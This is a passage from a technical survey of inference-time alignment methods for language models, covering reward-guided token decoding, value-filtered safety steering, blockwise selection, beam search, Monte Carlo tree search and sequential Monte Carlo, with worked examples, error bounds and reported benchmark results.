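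Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on dialogue, with replies of up to 128 tokens. Greedy guidance with a strength of 1.5 raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding. This percentage is hard to interpret because preference training determines only the differences between rewards, which leaves the zero point of the scale arbitrary. In a separate comparison on 300 prompts, GPT-4 preferred ARGS or called a tie 64.33% of the time. Increasing $k$ from 10 to 40 made little difference.

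As the guidance strength increased, the reward rose and then fell. The same reward model guided the decoder and graded the replies, so a mismatch between two reward models can't explain the decline. Khanov and colleagues suspect that strong guidance favours short-term reward. This would fit Rashid and colleagues' theorem that a reward model trained on whole responses may score prefixes arbitrarily.

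ARGS is still a common baseline, but papers define it differently. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) defines it as adding the weighted reward to the generator's logits, while *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* defines it as adding the weighted reward to the probability. The two rules can choose different tokens at the same strength. In the three-token example, greedy decoding switches from "some" to "6" at a strength of about 8.5 if the decoder adds scores to log-probabilities, and at about 3.3 if it adds them to probabilities.

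### Intervening only when necessary

Reweighting can alter a response that would have been fine without it. *Selective Safety Steering* tries to avoid this by using a threshold instead of weights. The critic estimates the chance $V$ that the finished response will be safe. The decoder samples from the generator and rejects tokens for which $V$ is below a threshold $c$. In practice, it draws several candidates, keeps the first that passes, and takes the highest-scoring one if none does.

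With an exact critic, and as long as some token always passes, filtering never makes responses less safe on average. The paper also limits how often the filter interferes with a response that would have been safe. If the generator's response to a prompt is safe with probability $p$, the share of safe responses affected is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For $p=0.9$, a threshold of 0.2 affects at most 2.8% of safe responses, and a threshold of 0.5 at most 11%. The proof uses the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V)/V$. Among responses that turn out safe, these odds stay the same on average from one token to the next, so they seldom rise far above their starting value.

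Filtering is less attractive when many good outputs begin with unpromising prefixes. In the divisibility example, a threshold of 0.3 rejects "so", which has a value of 0.2. That raises accuracy but eliminates the 27% of correct solutions that recover after "so". Exact reweighting would keep all the correct solutions in their original proportions.

A real critic makes errors, so the bound no longer applies directly. The paper instead chooses the threshold using a separate set of safe responses, to target a given rate of unnecessary interventions. The measured rates stayed close to the targets.

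The experiments used generators from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. Every method used the same critic, so the experiments compare decoding rules more cleanly than most. At a given level of safety, filtering kept responses more similar to the generator's own than ARGS, Controlled Decoding or a third method did. Its balance of safety and helpfulness was comparable to theirs and sometimes better. One weakness is that the same Llama model labelled the critic's training data and graded the responses.

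The paper also argues that filtering tolerates errors in the critic better than exponential weighting does. If scores can be off by up to $\eta$, exponential weights with a guidance strength of $\lambda$ can misplace as much as $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ of the probability at a single step, or about 20% for $\lambda=4$ and $\eta=0.1$. The filter makes mistakes only if some token's true value lies within $\eta$ of the threshold. If many tokens' values do, it can be worse than exponential weights.

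To test this, the researchers added random noise to the critic's scores. The table shows the share of harmless responses with no noise and with the most noise, which had a standard deviation twice that of the original scores.

| Dataset | Generator alone | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Controlled Decoding, no noise | Controlled Decoding, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
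| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.895 | 0.885 | 0.870 |

Filtering was ahead of Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons across five noise levels, which the paper takes as evidence of robustness. The test is good evidence that filtering made responses safer at these settings, but it does little to show that filtering is more robust to errors. Filtering was already ahead without noise, and on two of the three datasets noise worsened its results more than Controlled Decoding's. Controlled Decoding also ran at a strength of 0.2, the weakest setting in the main experiments, so its critic had little influence even without noise.

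### Choosing the penalty from a safety limit

To make responses both helpful and safe, the decoder can use a combined score, $r(y)-\mu h(y)$, where $r$ measures helpfulness, $h$ measures harm, and $\mu$ is the penalty on harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA) calculates $\mu$ from a limit on the average harm.

LARA first samples several responses from the generator for each of a small set of prompts. It can then reweight these samples to estimate the average harm under the tilted distribution for any penalty $\mu$. A higher penalty never increases this average, so a binary search finds the smallest penalty that keeps the average within the limit.

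The calculation is valid for a sampler that draws whole responses from the tilted distribution. Token-level methods generally don't, so, as the paper acknowledges, the penalty is only a reasonable guess for them and the limit may not hold. The paper treats the theory as applying directly to best-of-N, although best-of-N only approximates the tilted distribution. In the best-of-N tests, penalties smaller than the calculated one broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

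Token-level guidance performed poorly. The paper compared methods on 1,024 prompts, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator and separate reward models as judges. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q, the bootstrapped form of Controlled Decoding, all made responses safer but less helpful than the unguided generator's. Best-of-N had the best balance of safety and helpfulness of any method that left the generator frozen.

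With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, CD-Q did much better and was the strongest token-level method, while ARGS and PARGS still did badly on helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models, which suggests that its two ratings partly reflected a single overall grade.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment* attributes CD-Q's lead over ARGS and PARGS to CD-Q's critic, which predicts expected future reward. But Rashid and colleagues found that Controlled Decoding performed worse than both. The ranking seems to depend heavily on the task and on how each team implements other teams' methods.

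### How small errors accumulate

Even a critic that is nearly right about every prefix can give poor results over a long output. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with two examples.

Suppose the generator picks each token uniformly from *a*, *b* and *c*, and an output succeeds if it contains no *c*. The target distribution therefore gives *a* and *b* equal probability at every step. If the critic overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10% and is exact otherwise, the decoder weights *a*, *b* and *c* by 1.1, 1 and 0, so it picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524.

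One such step is harmless, but every step shifts the probabilities in the same direction, so the error accumulates. Total variation distance measures this error as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, so 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. Here the distance from the target is roughly 0.37 after 400 tokens and 0.98 after 10,000. In 10,000 tokens, the target produces about 5,000 *a*s, give or take 50, while the guided decoder produces about 5,240. A sequence of that length with equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s is around 85,000 times less likely under the guided decoder than under the target.

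Every guided output still succeeds because the critic correctly gives *c* no weight, so the example illustrates lost variety more than wrong answers. A more accurate critic also delays the problem. With an error of 1% instead of 10%, the distance would take about 37,000 tokens to reach 0.37.

Rohatgi and colleagues repeated the task with critics trained on rollouts, so the critics' errors arose from training rather than by design. The output of token-level guidance was further from the target than that of a decoder that could revise earlier tokens, and the gap widened with output length.

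In the second example, the critic gives each prefix the correct score for the prefix one token shorter. The generator picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at each of $n$ steps, and the reward is the fraction of 1s. At a temperature of $1/n$, the tilted distribution chooses 1 with probability $e/(1+e)$, or about 0.73. The critic's scores are always within a factor of 2 of the correct ones, but the two candidates at each step get the same score because they share the same earlier tokens. Rescaling cancels that score and leaves the generator's own probabilities.

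The expected reward is therefore 0.5, the same as without a critic, compared with 0.73 for the target. Unlike the first example, this one loses reward, whatever the length.

In practice, a critic may plausibly detect a mistake late, since the mistake may become obvious only when later text builds on it. In a test on sequences of brackets, Rohatgi and colleagues found that guided decoding often made its first mistake early, and that the trained critic's average score dropped sharply over the following tokens, after the decoder had already committed to the mistake.

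### Why the errors don't cancel

Let $\hat W$ be the critic's estimate of the average tilt $W$. To sample from the tilted distribution, the decoder should multiply a token's probability by the score of the new prefix and divide by the score of the old one, its parent. The actual algorithm never uses the parent's score. It divides by the average score of the next tokens,

$$N(y_{1:i})=\sum_z P(z\mid y_{1:i})\,\hat W(y_{1:i},z)$$

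For an exact critic, the two are equal. Otherwise, multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a complete output as

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;P(y)\,\hat W(y)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\hat W(y_{1:i})}{N(y_{1:i})}$$

Each fraction compares a prefix's score with the average score of its continuations. If the critic overrates a prefix, the decoder is too likely to choose it, and no later step corrects the error.

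In the first example, the average score of the continuations is always 1.05 times the true value of the prefix. The fraction is therefore 1.1/1.05 = 1.048 for a prefix ending in *a* and 1/1.05 = 0.952 for one ending in *b*. These factors multiply over the whole output. In the second example, the fractions cancel the reward's effect completely.

Dividing by the parent's score would make the errors cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the error in the final score. But the results wouldn't be probabilities, because they would sum to 0.95 after an *a* and 1.05 after a *b*. A decoder that only moves forward has to rescale them, while one that can backtrack can use the parent's score to decide when to undo a token.

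Rohatgi and colleagues prove that whenever every score is within a factor of $\kappa$ of the truth, the total variation distance after $n$ steps is at most $n\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$. For errors of 10%, this bound exceeds 1 at three steps and so guarantees nothing, although the actual distance in the first example grows far more slowly.

### Critics that are exact for another reward

The errors don't build up if each prefix's score equals the average score of its continuations under the generator. Every fraction in the product is then 1, and the decoder samples exactly from $P(y)\,\hat W(y)$, rescaled to sum to 1. The critic is therefore exact for a slightly different reward, given by its own scores for finished outputs. If those scores are all within a factor of 1.1 of the truth, each output's probability is within a factor of 1.21 of its correct value, however long the output is.

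Training a critic by regression on copied labels does not ensure that it satisfies this condition. An implicit critic scores a prefix by the log-ratio of a trained language model's probability to a fixed one's. It satisfies the condition automatically if the fixed model is the generator, and guided decoding at the matching strength then amounts to sampling from the trained model. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier findings that implicit critics guide individual tokens better than explicit ones.

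The explanation doesn't apply when a pair of small models guides a large generator, because the pair's scores average correctly only over the small reference model's completions.

An implicit critic can satisfy the condition and still be inaccurate. Suppose one favoured *a* in the first example, so that the trained model chose it 52.4% of the time. The decoder would drift away from the target exactly as before. The guarantee wouldn't apply, because the critic's score for a sequence of 400 *a*s would be more than 100 million times too high, rather than 10% too high. An implicit critic avoids the errors that rescaling adds, but its own token-level errors still multiply. Keeping the total accurate over a long output may be harder than learning to score each prefix separately.

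## Choosing among longer candidate blocks

Errors build up in token-level guidance partly because the decoder relies on the critic at every token. A decoder can consult the critic less often by letting the generator write a whole block before each choice. Mudgal and colleagues tested a simple version, which works as follows:

1. Sample $K$ continuations of the current prefix from the unguided generator, each $M$ tokens long.
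2. Attach each continuation to the prefix and have the critic score the result.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest score and discard the others.
4. Repeat from the longer prefix until the chosen continuation contains the end marker.

In the divisibility example, the generator writes "so" with probability 0.6 and "but" with probability 0.4. With $K=4$, there is an 87% chance that at least one candidate begins with "but". If the blocks are long enough, the candidates that begin with "so" will already contain the wrong total of 48, which is easier to recognise as a mistake than the word "so". A critic that detects mistakes a few tokens late can still be useful. The method also works without the generator's logits, as long as the generator can continue a given prefix.

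### From single tokens to whole responses

With $M=1$, the critic chooses among individual sampled tokens. When $M$ is the full response length, the method is best-of-N with $N=K$. The table shows what happens between these extremes for a 1,024-token response with $K=6$. The generator writes 6,144 tokens in every case.

| Block length $M$ | Choices | Critic scores | Wait before the first text is final | Bound on KL divergence |
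|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 6,144 | 1 token | 981 |
| 32 | 32 | 192 | 32 tokens | 30.7 |
| 256 | 4 | 24 | 256 tokens | 3.8 |
| 1,024 (best-of-6) | 1 | 6 | 1,024 tokens | 0.96 |

The wait for the first text matters when a person is reading the output as it appears. Best-of-N can't show anything until all the candidates are complete, whereas a blockwise decoder can display each block as soon as it is chosen.

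The last column uses the best-of-N bound for each block. Choosing the best of $K$ samples adds at most $\log K-(K-1)/K$ to the KL divergence. For $K=6$, this is 1.79 − 0.83 = 0.96 per block, so four blocks add at most 3.8. The bound is very loose for short blocks, because several samples are often identical. If the generator gives the best token a probability of 0.9, choosing the best of six samples adds about 0.11.

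Selection improves a response more when the critic chooses more often. Suppose a response has three blocks, and its quality is the sum of three independent scores, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the critic judges each block perfectly, the best of six candidates for each block has an average score of 1.27, for a total of 3.80. Choosing the best of six complete responses gives an average of 2.19. It takes about 50 complete responses to reach an average of 3.90.

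But a choice made after a longer block can use more information. In the earlier example, A always earns 0.5, while B earns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, and the generator picks each equally often. With one-token blocks and $K=4$, a critic that predicts plain values picks A whenever at least one candidate is A, and the expected reward is 0.49. Choosing among four complete outputs raises it to 0.79, because the critic can score each B output by whether it succeeded.

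### Block experiments in Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues first used response length as the reward. Blockwise selection using their bootstrapped critic and $K=6$ gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. This match is plausible for a response of about three blocks, because three choices among six candidates have a combined KL bound of 2.88, compared with 2.93 for one choice among 50.

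The critic trained on copied labels did much worse in the same test, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect its noisier predictions were the reason. Noise is especially harmful when only the highest-scoring candidate is kept, because the critic has often overrated that candidate.

Length is an unusually easy reward to predict. On helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue, blockwise selection with either critic substantially improved the responses, while token-level guidance helped little. But neither critic matched best-of-N, and the bootstrapped critic also fell short of it on summaries. This is probably because best-of-N used the original reward model to score finished responses, and that model predicted human preferences in dialogue better than the critics did.

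In the dialogue task, shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between quality and KL divergence. Part of this gap may come from using the KL bound instead of measuring the divergence directly, since the bound overstates it most for short blocks. Mudgal and colleagues did not try blocks longer than 32 tokens because the savings over best-of-N would disappear.

### Beam search and parallel beams

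Blockwise selection keeps only one prefix, so every later candidate inherits any mistake in it. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several. In *Value-Guided Search*, Wang and colleagues generate $N$ blocks per round and extend each surviving prefix in $w$ ways:

1. Sample $N$ first blocks from the prompt.
2. Score all the resulting prefixes with the critic.
3. Keep the $N/w$ prefixes with the highest scores.
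4. Sample $w$ new blocks from each unfinished prefix.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when all the surviving responses are finished.

Wang and colleagues call $w$ the beam width, although many papers use that term for the number of prefixes kept. With $N=4$ and $w=2$, the decoder keeps two prefixes and extends each in two ways. With $w=N$, it keeps one prefix, as in blockwise selection.

The surviving prefixes can still become similar, because the descendants of one high-scoring block may displace all the others. Parallel beams prevent this from happening across the whole search:

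1. Divide the budget equally among several independent beam searches.
2. Run each search from the original prompt, without comparing its prefixes with those of the other searches.
3. Collect the finished responses from all the searches and choose a final answer.

For the last step, Wang and colleagues use a weighted vote, which adds up the critic's scores for all responses that give the same answer. One overrated response therefore has less influence than it would if they picked the highest-scoring response. Suppose three responses to the divisibility problem answer 42, with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and two answer 48, with scores of 0.9 and 0.2. The highest-scoring response gives 48, but the weighted vote gives 42, by 2.1 to 1.1.

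### How much value-guided search gains

Wang and colleagues tested their 1.5-billion-parameter critic on the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), two school mathematics competitions, using two years of each. Each year's contest had 30 problems. The search used blocks of 4,096 tokens, $w=2$ and a weighted vote, with parallel beams for larger budgets. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

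| Generator and method | Generations per problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, majority vote | 256 | 71.0 | 38.9 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 39.7 |
| 1.5B, weighted vote without search | 256 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| 1.5B, search | 256 | 72.0 | 46.7 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 45.7 |
| 7B, majority vote | 128 | 77.1 | 56.5 | 34.7 | 33.8 | 50.5 |
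| 7B, search | 128 | 82.2 | 59.4 | 42.8 | 41.1 | 56.4 |
| 14B, majority vote | 64 | 80.6 | 67.0 | 40.6 | 50.1 | 59.6 |
| 14B, search | 64 | 86.7 | 59.6 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 61.0 |

The paper's abstract lists a budget of 64 generations for the 45.7% result, but its detailed results list 256. The 256 figure is almost certainly right, since 64 was the budget for the 14-billion-parameter generator.

With the smallest generator, search combined with a critic-weighted vote was 6.0 points more accurate than a majority vote. Weighting the votes, which needs no guidance during generation, accounted for 3.5 points of this gain, and search added the other 2.5. Search brought no such benefit when the final step picked the highest-scoring response instead of taking a vote.

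The critic's choices during the search seem to matter. When Wang and colleagues chose blocks at random and used the critic only to weight the final vote, accuracy was lower. Part of the benefit may come from avoiding solutions that never finish. Up to half of the small generator's responses reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, and the critic was trained with such responses labeled as failures. Search shortened the average response from 12,793 to 11,219 tokens.

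In one case, with the 14-billion-parameter generator on the 2025 AIME, search scored 59.6% and a majority vote scored 67.0%. The difference is only about two problems out of 30, but it illustrates how a critic trained on a small model's completions can steer a larger model toward worse answers.

Wang and colleagues tested block lengths from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 AIME, and 4,096 worked best at all three budgets they tried. Blocks of that length allow up to four choices per response. They also compared values of $w$ on that contest and found that 2 worked best, whereas earlier studies had favoured 4. Tuning on the 2024 AIME probably doesn't explain the small generator's gains, since search beat a majority vote by only 1 point there and by 7 to 8.5 points on the other contests.

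The amount of computation the critic adds is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimate that a critic the same size as the generator adds only 0.024%, but they count just one token per critic call, and a separate critic has to read every token in the block. By their own formula for the generator, a critic of equal size would roughly double the total arithmetic. A smaller critic would add about 21% for the 7-billion-parameter generator and 11% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Reading a block is still much faster than writing it, because the critic can process all the tokens in parallel.

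### Pruning by likelihood

A decoder can also run beam search without a critic, keeping the prefixes to which the generator assigns the highest probability and using a reward model only to choose among the finished responses. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses the regret of this method, which is the gap between the reward of the best response and the expected reward of the decoder's output.

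At every step, the decoder samples $N$ next tokens from each surviving prefix and uses their frequencies to estimate the generator's probabilities. It then keeps the $b$ prefixes with the highest estimated probabilities. The analysis makes three assumptions:

- The reward model has a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon^2$ on the generator's own responses.
- There is a single best response $y^*$, with a reward of 1, and the reward model's error on it is at most $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$.
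- At every length $t$, the first $t$ tokens of the best response are more probable than any other prefix of that length by a minimum margin $\kappa>0$:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{P(y_i^*\mid y^*_{1:i-1})}{P(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1})}\ge\kappa$$

The third assumption is very strong. It fails at the first choice in the divisibility example, where the better word, "but", is less probable than "so".

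He and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without it. The response is a single token, and the best token has probability 1/8 while a useless one has probability 7/8. The decoder samples $N$ tokens and keeps only the more frequent one, so it discards the best token with probability at least 3/4 for every $N$. Drawing more samples eventually raises this probability, because the sample frequencies get closer to the true probabilities and the decoder almost always keeps the useless token.

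Here, a larger budget increases the number of samples per prefix but not the number of prefixes kept. Keeping two prefixes would solve the problem once both tokens appeared in the sample. He et al. show more generally that a wider beam can keep the best prefix even when a limited number of competitors are more probable. A good critic could also solve the problem by giving the best token a higher score.

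Even when the third assumption holds, rare tokens can crowd out the best prefix. He et al. construct a case in which every token of the best response has probability $1/C$, and ordinary beam search loses that response at least half the time unless the number of samples per prefix, $N$, exceeds $C^2/16$. For $C=50$, 156 samples per prefix are too few. But the construction needs a vocabulary much larger than $C^4$, which for $C=50$ is 6.25 million tokens, far more than language models use.

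One remedy is to discard tokens whose observed frequency falls below a threshold. The number of samples needed per prefix then grows nearly in proportion to the per-step coverage $C_{\text{step}}$, the inverse probability of the best response's least likely token. For a fixed margin $\kappa$, the total number of samples needed to keep the best response in the beam grows polynomially with its length, whereas best-of-N can need exponentially many for the corresponding guarantee. The ideal threshold depends on the unknown best response, so the practical version sets it to 0.3 times the frequency of the most common token.

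The regret bound for the filtered method is

$$\text{regret}\le\Pr(\text{search loses }y^*)+\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+2\sqrt{C_{\text{seq}}\,\epsilon^2}$$

where $C_{\text{seq}}$ is the inverse probability of the whole best response. More samples reduce the first term but not the last. If the best response has ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, then $C_{\text{seq}}=1{,}024$. With $\epsilon^2=0.01$, the last term is 6.4, although regret can never exceed 1. The bound is useful for long responses only if the reward model is extremely accurate. He and colleagues also prove that some problems really do have a regret proportional to this last term, so a better proof could not remove it in general.

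On 500 matrix multiplications, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model solved 38.8% with filtered beam search, 37.2% with ordinary beam search and 33.2% with best-of-N, using similar numbers of sampled tokens. The gap between the two beam searches is eight problems, too small to show that filtering helped. Matrix multiplication also suits likelihood-based pruning, because the correct digit at each step is often the most probable one.

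### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search never returns to a prefix it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores several futures before committing to the next token, and can return to a neglected branch while it explores. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, use the following procedure for each token:

1. **Select.** Start at the current prefix and move through the tree, choosing the token $z$ with the highest selection score, until reaching a prefix that the search has not yet explored.
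2. **Expand.** Add the generator's $k$ most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. **Evaluate.** Score the new prefix with the critic, or use the actual reward if the text is finished.
4. **Back up.** Update the average value and the visit count of every prefix on the path back to the start.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for a fixed number of simulations, then choose the next token according to how often the search visited each branch.

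The selection score is

$$Q(z)+c\,P(z)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_z}$$

where $Q(z)$ is the current estimate of the value after adding $z$, $P(z)$ is the generator's probability for $z$, $n$ counts the visits to the current prefix, and $n_z$ counts the visits to the branch for $z$. The second term favours tokens that are probable but little explored, and the constant $c$ sets its weight.

This look-ahead can correct the problem with plain values in the A/B example. The critic initially gives B a value of 0.4, below A's 0.5. Once the search has tried both tokens that can follow B, it mostly revisits the successful one, so B's average value rises above A's and comes to reflect what a guided decoder can achieve after B.

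### Reusing a critic from reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues guided a finished generator with the value model from its own training, so they didn't need to train a new critic. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains this value model alongside the generator to predict the reward from unfinished outputs. Developers usually discard it after training. Because the two were trained together, the critic had learned from prefixes generated by the model it would guide.

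The standard search starts new branches with a value of zero. PPO's values can be in the tens, so the first branch tried could look far better than all the others, and the search then behaved almost like greedy decoding. An important change, starting each new branch with its parent's value, solved the problem.

One task was to continue a negative passage in a positive tone, or the reverse. Tree search raised the success rate from 52.4% to 86.7% for positive continuations and from 65.3% to 91.1% for negative ones. Human judges also preferred the tone of its continuations, but they more often rated the ordinary samples as on topic. On a separate toxicity test, the average score of the most toxic continuation per prompt fell from 0.188 to 0.124.

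Best-of-50 barely changed the success rates on the tone task, scoring 51.5% and 65.6%. This is surprising, because even a moderately accurate judge should find a good continuation among 50. The baseline used the value model to judge finished continuations, and the model may have been poor at this. Using the actual reward to choose among the 50 would have been a stronger test.

The improvement was much smaller for a helpful and harmless chatbot, where the average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75. Replacing the value model with the ordinary reward model lowered the average to 1.70, consistent with the view that a critic should learn from prefixes. Choosing tokens by the value model's scores without tree search gave only 0.89. But that version used the generator's probabilities only to shortlist tokens, so its poor result is weak evidence about the usual form of token-level guidance.

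The search ran 50 simulations per token. Liu and colleagues estimate that this makes generation about 100 times slower if the critic and generator are the same size, not counting any speedup from reusing parts of the tree for the next token.

### When looking ahead is worth the cost

Feng and colleagues compared tree search with simpler methods on five tasks. In four of them, each branch of the tree was a sentence or similar step. In the dialogue task, each branch was a single token, and responses could be up to 64 tokens long. The table shows the percentage of problems solved or chess games won, and the average reward for dialogue.

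| Method | Grade-school maths | Game of 24 | Logic puzzles | Chess endgames | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 41.4 | 12.7 | 48.8 | 58.1 | 0.32 |
| Keep the highest-value branch | 52.5 | 64.8 | 94.4 | 67.8 | −1.30 |
| MCTS | 51.9 | 63.3 | 99.4 | 96.9 | 2.22 |
| Sample complete outputs and use a critic to choose | 52.3 | 50.6 | 83.2 | 73.8 | 1.52 |

Feng and colleagues gave the last method about as much computation as tree search, and somewhat more on three tasks. On grade-school maths, tree search was no more accurate than generating about 500 tokens of complete solutions and taking a weighted vote. Simply keeping the highest-value branch was also enough there and in the Game of 24.

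Tree search helped most in chess and dialogue, which required many more decisions than the other tasks. In dialogue, choosing the token the critic scored highest at each step was worse than using no critic, while MCTS with the same critic did much better. Looking ahead may not be the only reason, since the MCTS selection rule also uses the generator's probabilities.

None of these methods can choose a continuation that the generator never proposes. In the Game of 24, increasing the number of candidate steps per branch from 6 to 50 raised the accuracy of MCTS from 41.6% to 74.5%. Accuracy rose almost identically when the search simply kept the highest-value branch, from 43.2% to 74.6%, so on this task having more candidate steps mattered far more than using a more elaborate search.

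## Resampling and backtracking: revising earlier choices

Blockwise selection and beam search drop prefixes permanently, which can go wrong even when the critic's values are exact. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the generator picks 20 binary digits at random. An output that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Every output that starts with 1 gets about 0.002. Throughout the first ten digits, a prefix starting with 1 has a value of about 0.002, and one starting with 0 has half that. Unless beam search keeps more than 512 prefixes, it therefore drops every prefix starting with 0 and ends up with a reward of about 0.002. Sampling in proportion to value would start with 0 a third of the time and get an average reward of about 0.33.

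Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) and stochastic backtracking both sample in this way. SMC extends many prefixes in parallel and repeatedly reallocates computation among them, while backtracking deletes tokens from a single prefix.

### One round of Sequential Monte Carlo

SMC, also called particle filtering, is older than language models and has uses such as tracking a robot's position. Each particle is a prefix, and the procedure is as follows:

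1. Start $N$ particles at the prompt.
2. Let the generator extend each particle by one step, which may be a token or a block.
3. Give each particle a weight equal to its new score divided by its previous score.
4. Draw $N$ particles from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. This copies some particles and drops others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the outputs are complete, then return one of the survivors at random.

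Suppose four particles are partway through the divisibility problem. One has continued with "so" and three with "but". The table shows the next round.

| Particle | Previous score | New text | New score | Weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "so" | 0.20 | "there are 48" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 2: "but" | 0.80 | "some" | 0.90 | 1.125 | 1.59 |
| 3: "but" | 0.80 | "6" | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.70 |
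| 4: "but" | 0.80 | "5" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The weights add up to 2.825, so particle 3 has a 42% chance of filling each of the four places in the next round. A typical draw might contain two copies of particle 2 and two of particle 3, and all four then continue independently.

Although particle 4's new score is four times particle 1's, the two get the same weight because the previous round already favoured "but" over "so" by four to one. Weighting by the new scores alone would count that preference twice.

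With one particle, resampling has no alternatives to choose from, so SMC reduces to unguided generation. As the number of particles grows, the output approaches the tilted distribution.

### Why errors along the way can cancel

As before, let $\hat W$ be the critic's estimate of the average tilt. For an output of $H$ steps, the weights along one particle's history multiply to

$$\frac{\hat W(y_{1:1})}{\hat W(\varnothing)}\cdot\frac{\hat W(y_{1:2})}{\hat W(y_{1:1})}\cdots\frac{\hat W(y_{1:H})}{\hat W(y_{1:H-1})}=\frac{\hat W(y_{1:H})}{\hat W(\varnothing)}$$

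where $\varnothing$ is the bare prompt. Every intermediate score cancels. If the critic gives "so" twice the score it deserves, the particle's weight is twice too high in that round and half what it should be in the next. Only the final score matters, and a checker can often supply that exactly. Token-level guidance has no such correction.

The correction can come too late, however. If overrated "so" particles have already displaced every "but" particle, lowering their weights can't bring the others back. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, make this precise. Let $\nu(y)$ be the share of the final weight that falls on output $y$, and let $\hat Z$ be the product of the average weights from all the rounds, multiplied by $\hat W(\varnothing)$. If the final scores are exact and the others are positive, then

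$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Z\,\nu(y)\big]=Z\,\pi^*(y)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the tilted distribution and $Z$ its normalising constant. So if we ran SMC many times and counted each run in proportion to its $\hat Z$, we would get exactly the right distribution, however inaccurate the intermediate scores were. Someone who takes one output from one run ignores $\hat Z$. The resulting error is at most half the average relative difference between $\hat Z$ and $Z$, and more particles reduce that difference.

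### Twisted SMC and particles for reasoning

In Zhao and colleagues' twisted SMC, a learned twist function supplies the intermediate scores. The particles don't have to come from the generator's own next-token distribution. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, give the weight when some other distribution $q$ proposes the next token:

$$\frac{P(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1})}{q(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1})}\cdot\frac{\hat W(y_{1:i})}{\hat W(y_{1:i-1})}$$

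If $q$ is token-level guidance, an obvious choice, the weight simplifies to $\bar W(y_{1:i-1})/\hat W(y_{1:i-1})$, where $\bar W$ is the average score of the prefix's possible continuations. This weight is the inverse of the error factor that token-level guidance introduces at each step. In the earlier example, where the critic's scores are 10% too high for every prefix ending in *a*, a particle gets a weight of 1.05/1.1 = 0.95 after an *a* and 1.05 after a *b*. SMC can therefore propose tokens with token-level guidance and remove the resulting bias by resampling.

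Puri and colleagues (2025) applied particle methods to mathematical reasoning, using a process reward model for the scores. They found that SMC was more accurate than best-of-N on average. Rohatgi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that sampling works better than searching for the highest score when the critic is imperfect.

### How many particles are enough?

Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between SMC's output and the tilted distribution is at most

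$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,C_{\text{step}}\,(C_{\chi^2}+1)}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of particles, $H$ the number of steps, and $C_{\text{step}}$ the per-step coverage, the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single step. The remaining symbol, $C_{\chi^2}$, measures the critic's error. At each prefix length, let $\rho=\hat W/W$ be the ratio of the critic's score to the true one. The chi-squared divergence for that length is

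$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\rho]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[1/\rho]-1$$

and $C_{\chi^2}$ is an upper limit on this quantity at every length. It is zero if the critic is exact, or if it is wrong by the same factor for all prefixes of a given length. It reaches 1 if, for example, the critic overrates half of the target's prefixes by a factor of 5.8 relative to the other half.

Suppose there are 50 steps, $C_{\text{step}}=2$ and $C_{\chi^2}=1$, and we want an error of at most 0.1. The bound gives $N=50^2\times2\times2/0.1^2$, or one million particles, which is impractical for one answer. The bound is more useful for showing how the number of particles grows. Doubling the number of steps quadruples it, while replacing an exact critic with this rather inaccurate one only doubles it. Sampling without prefix scores could take as many as $2^{50}$ attempts, or about $10^{15}$.

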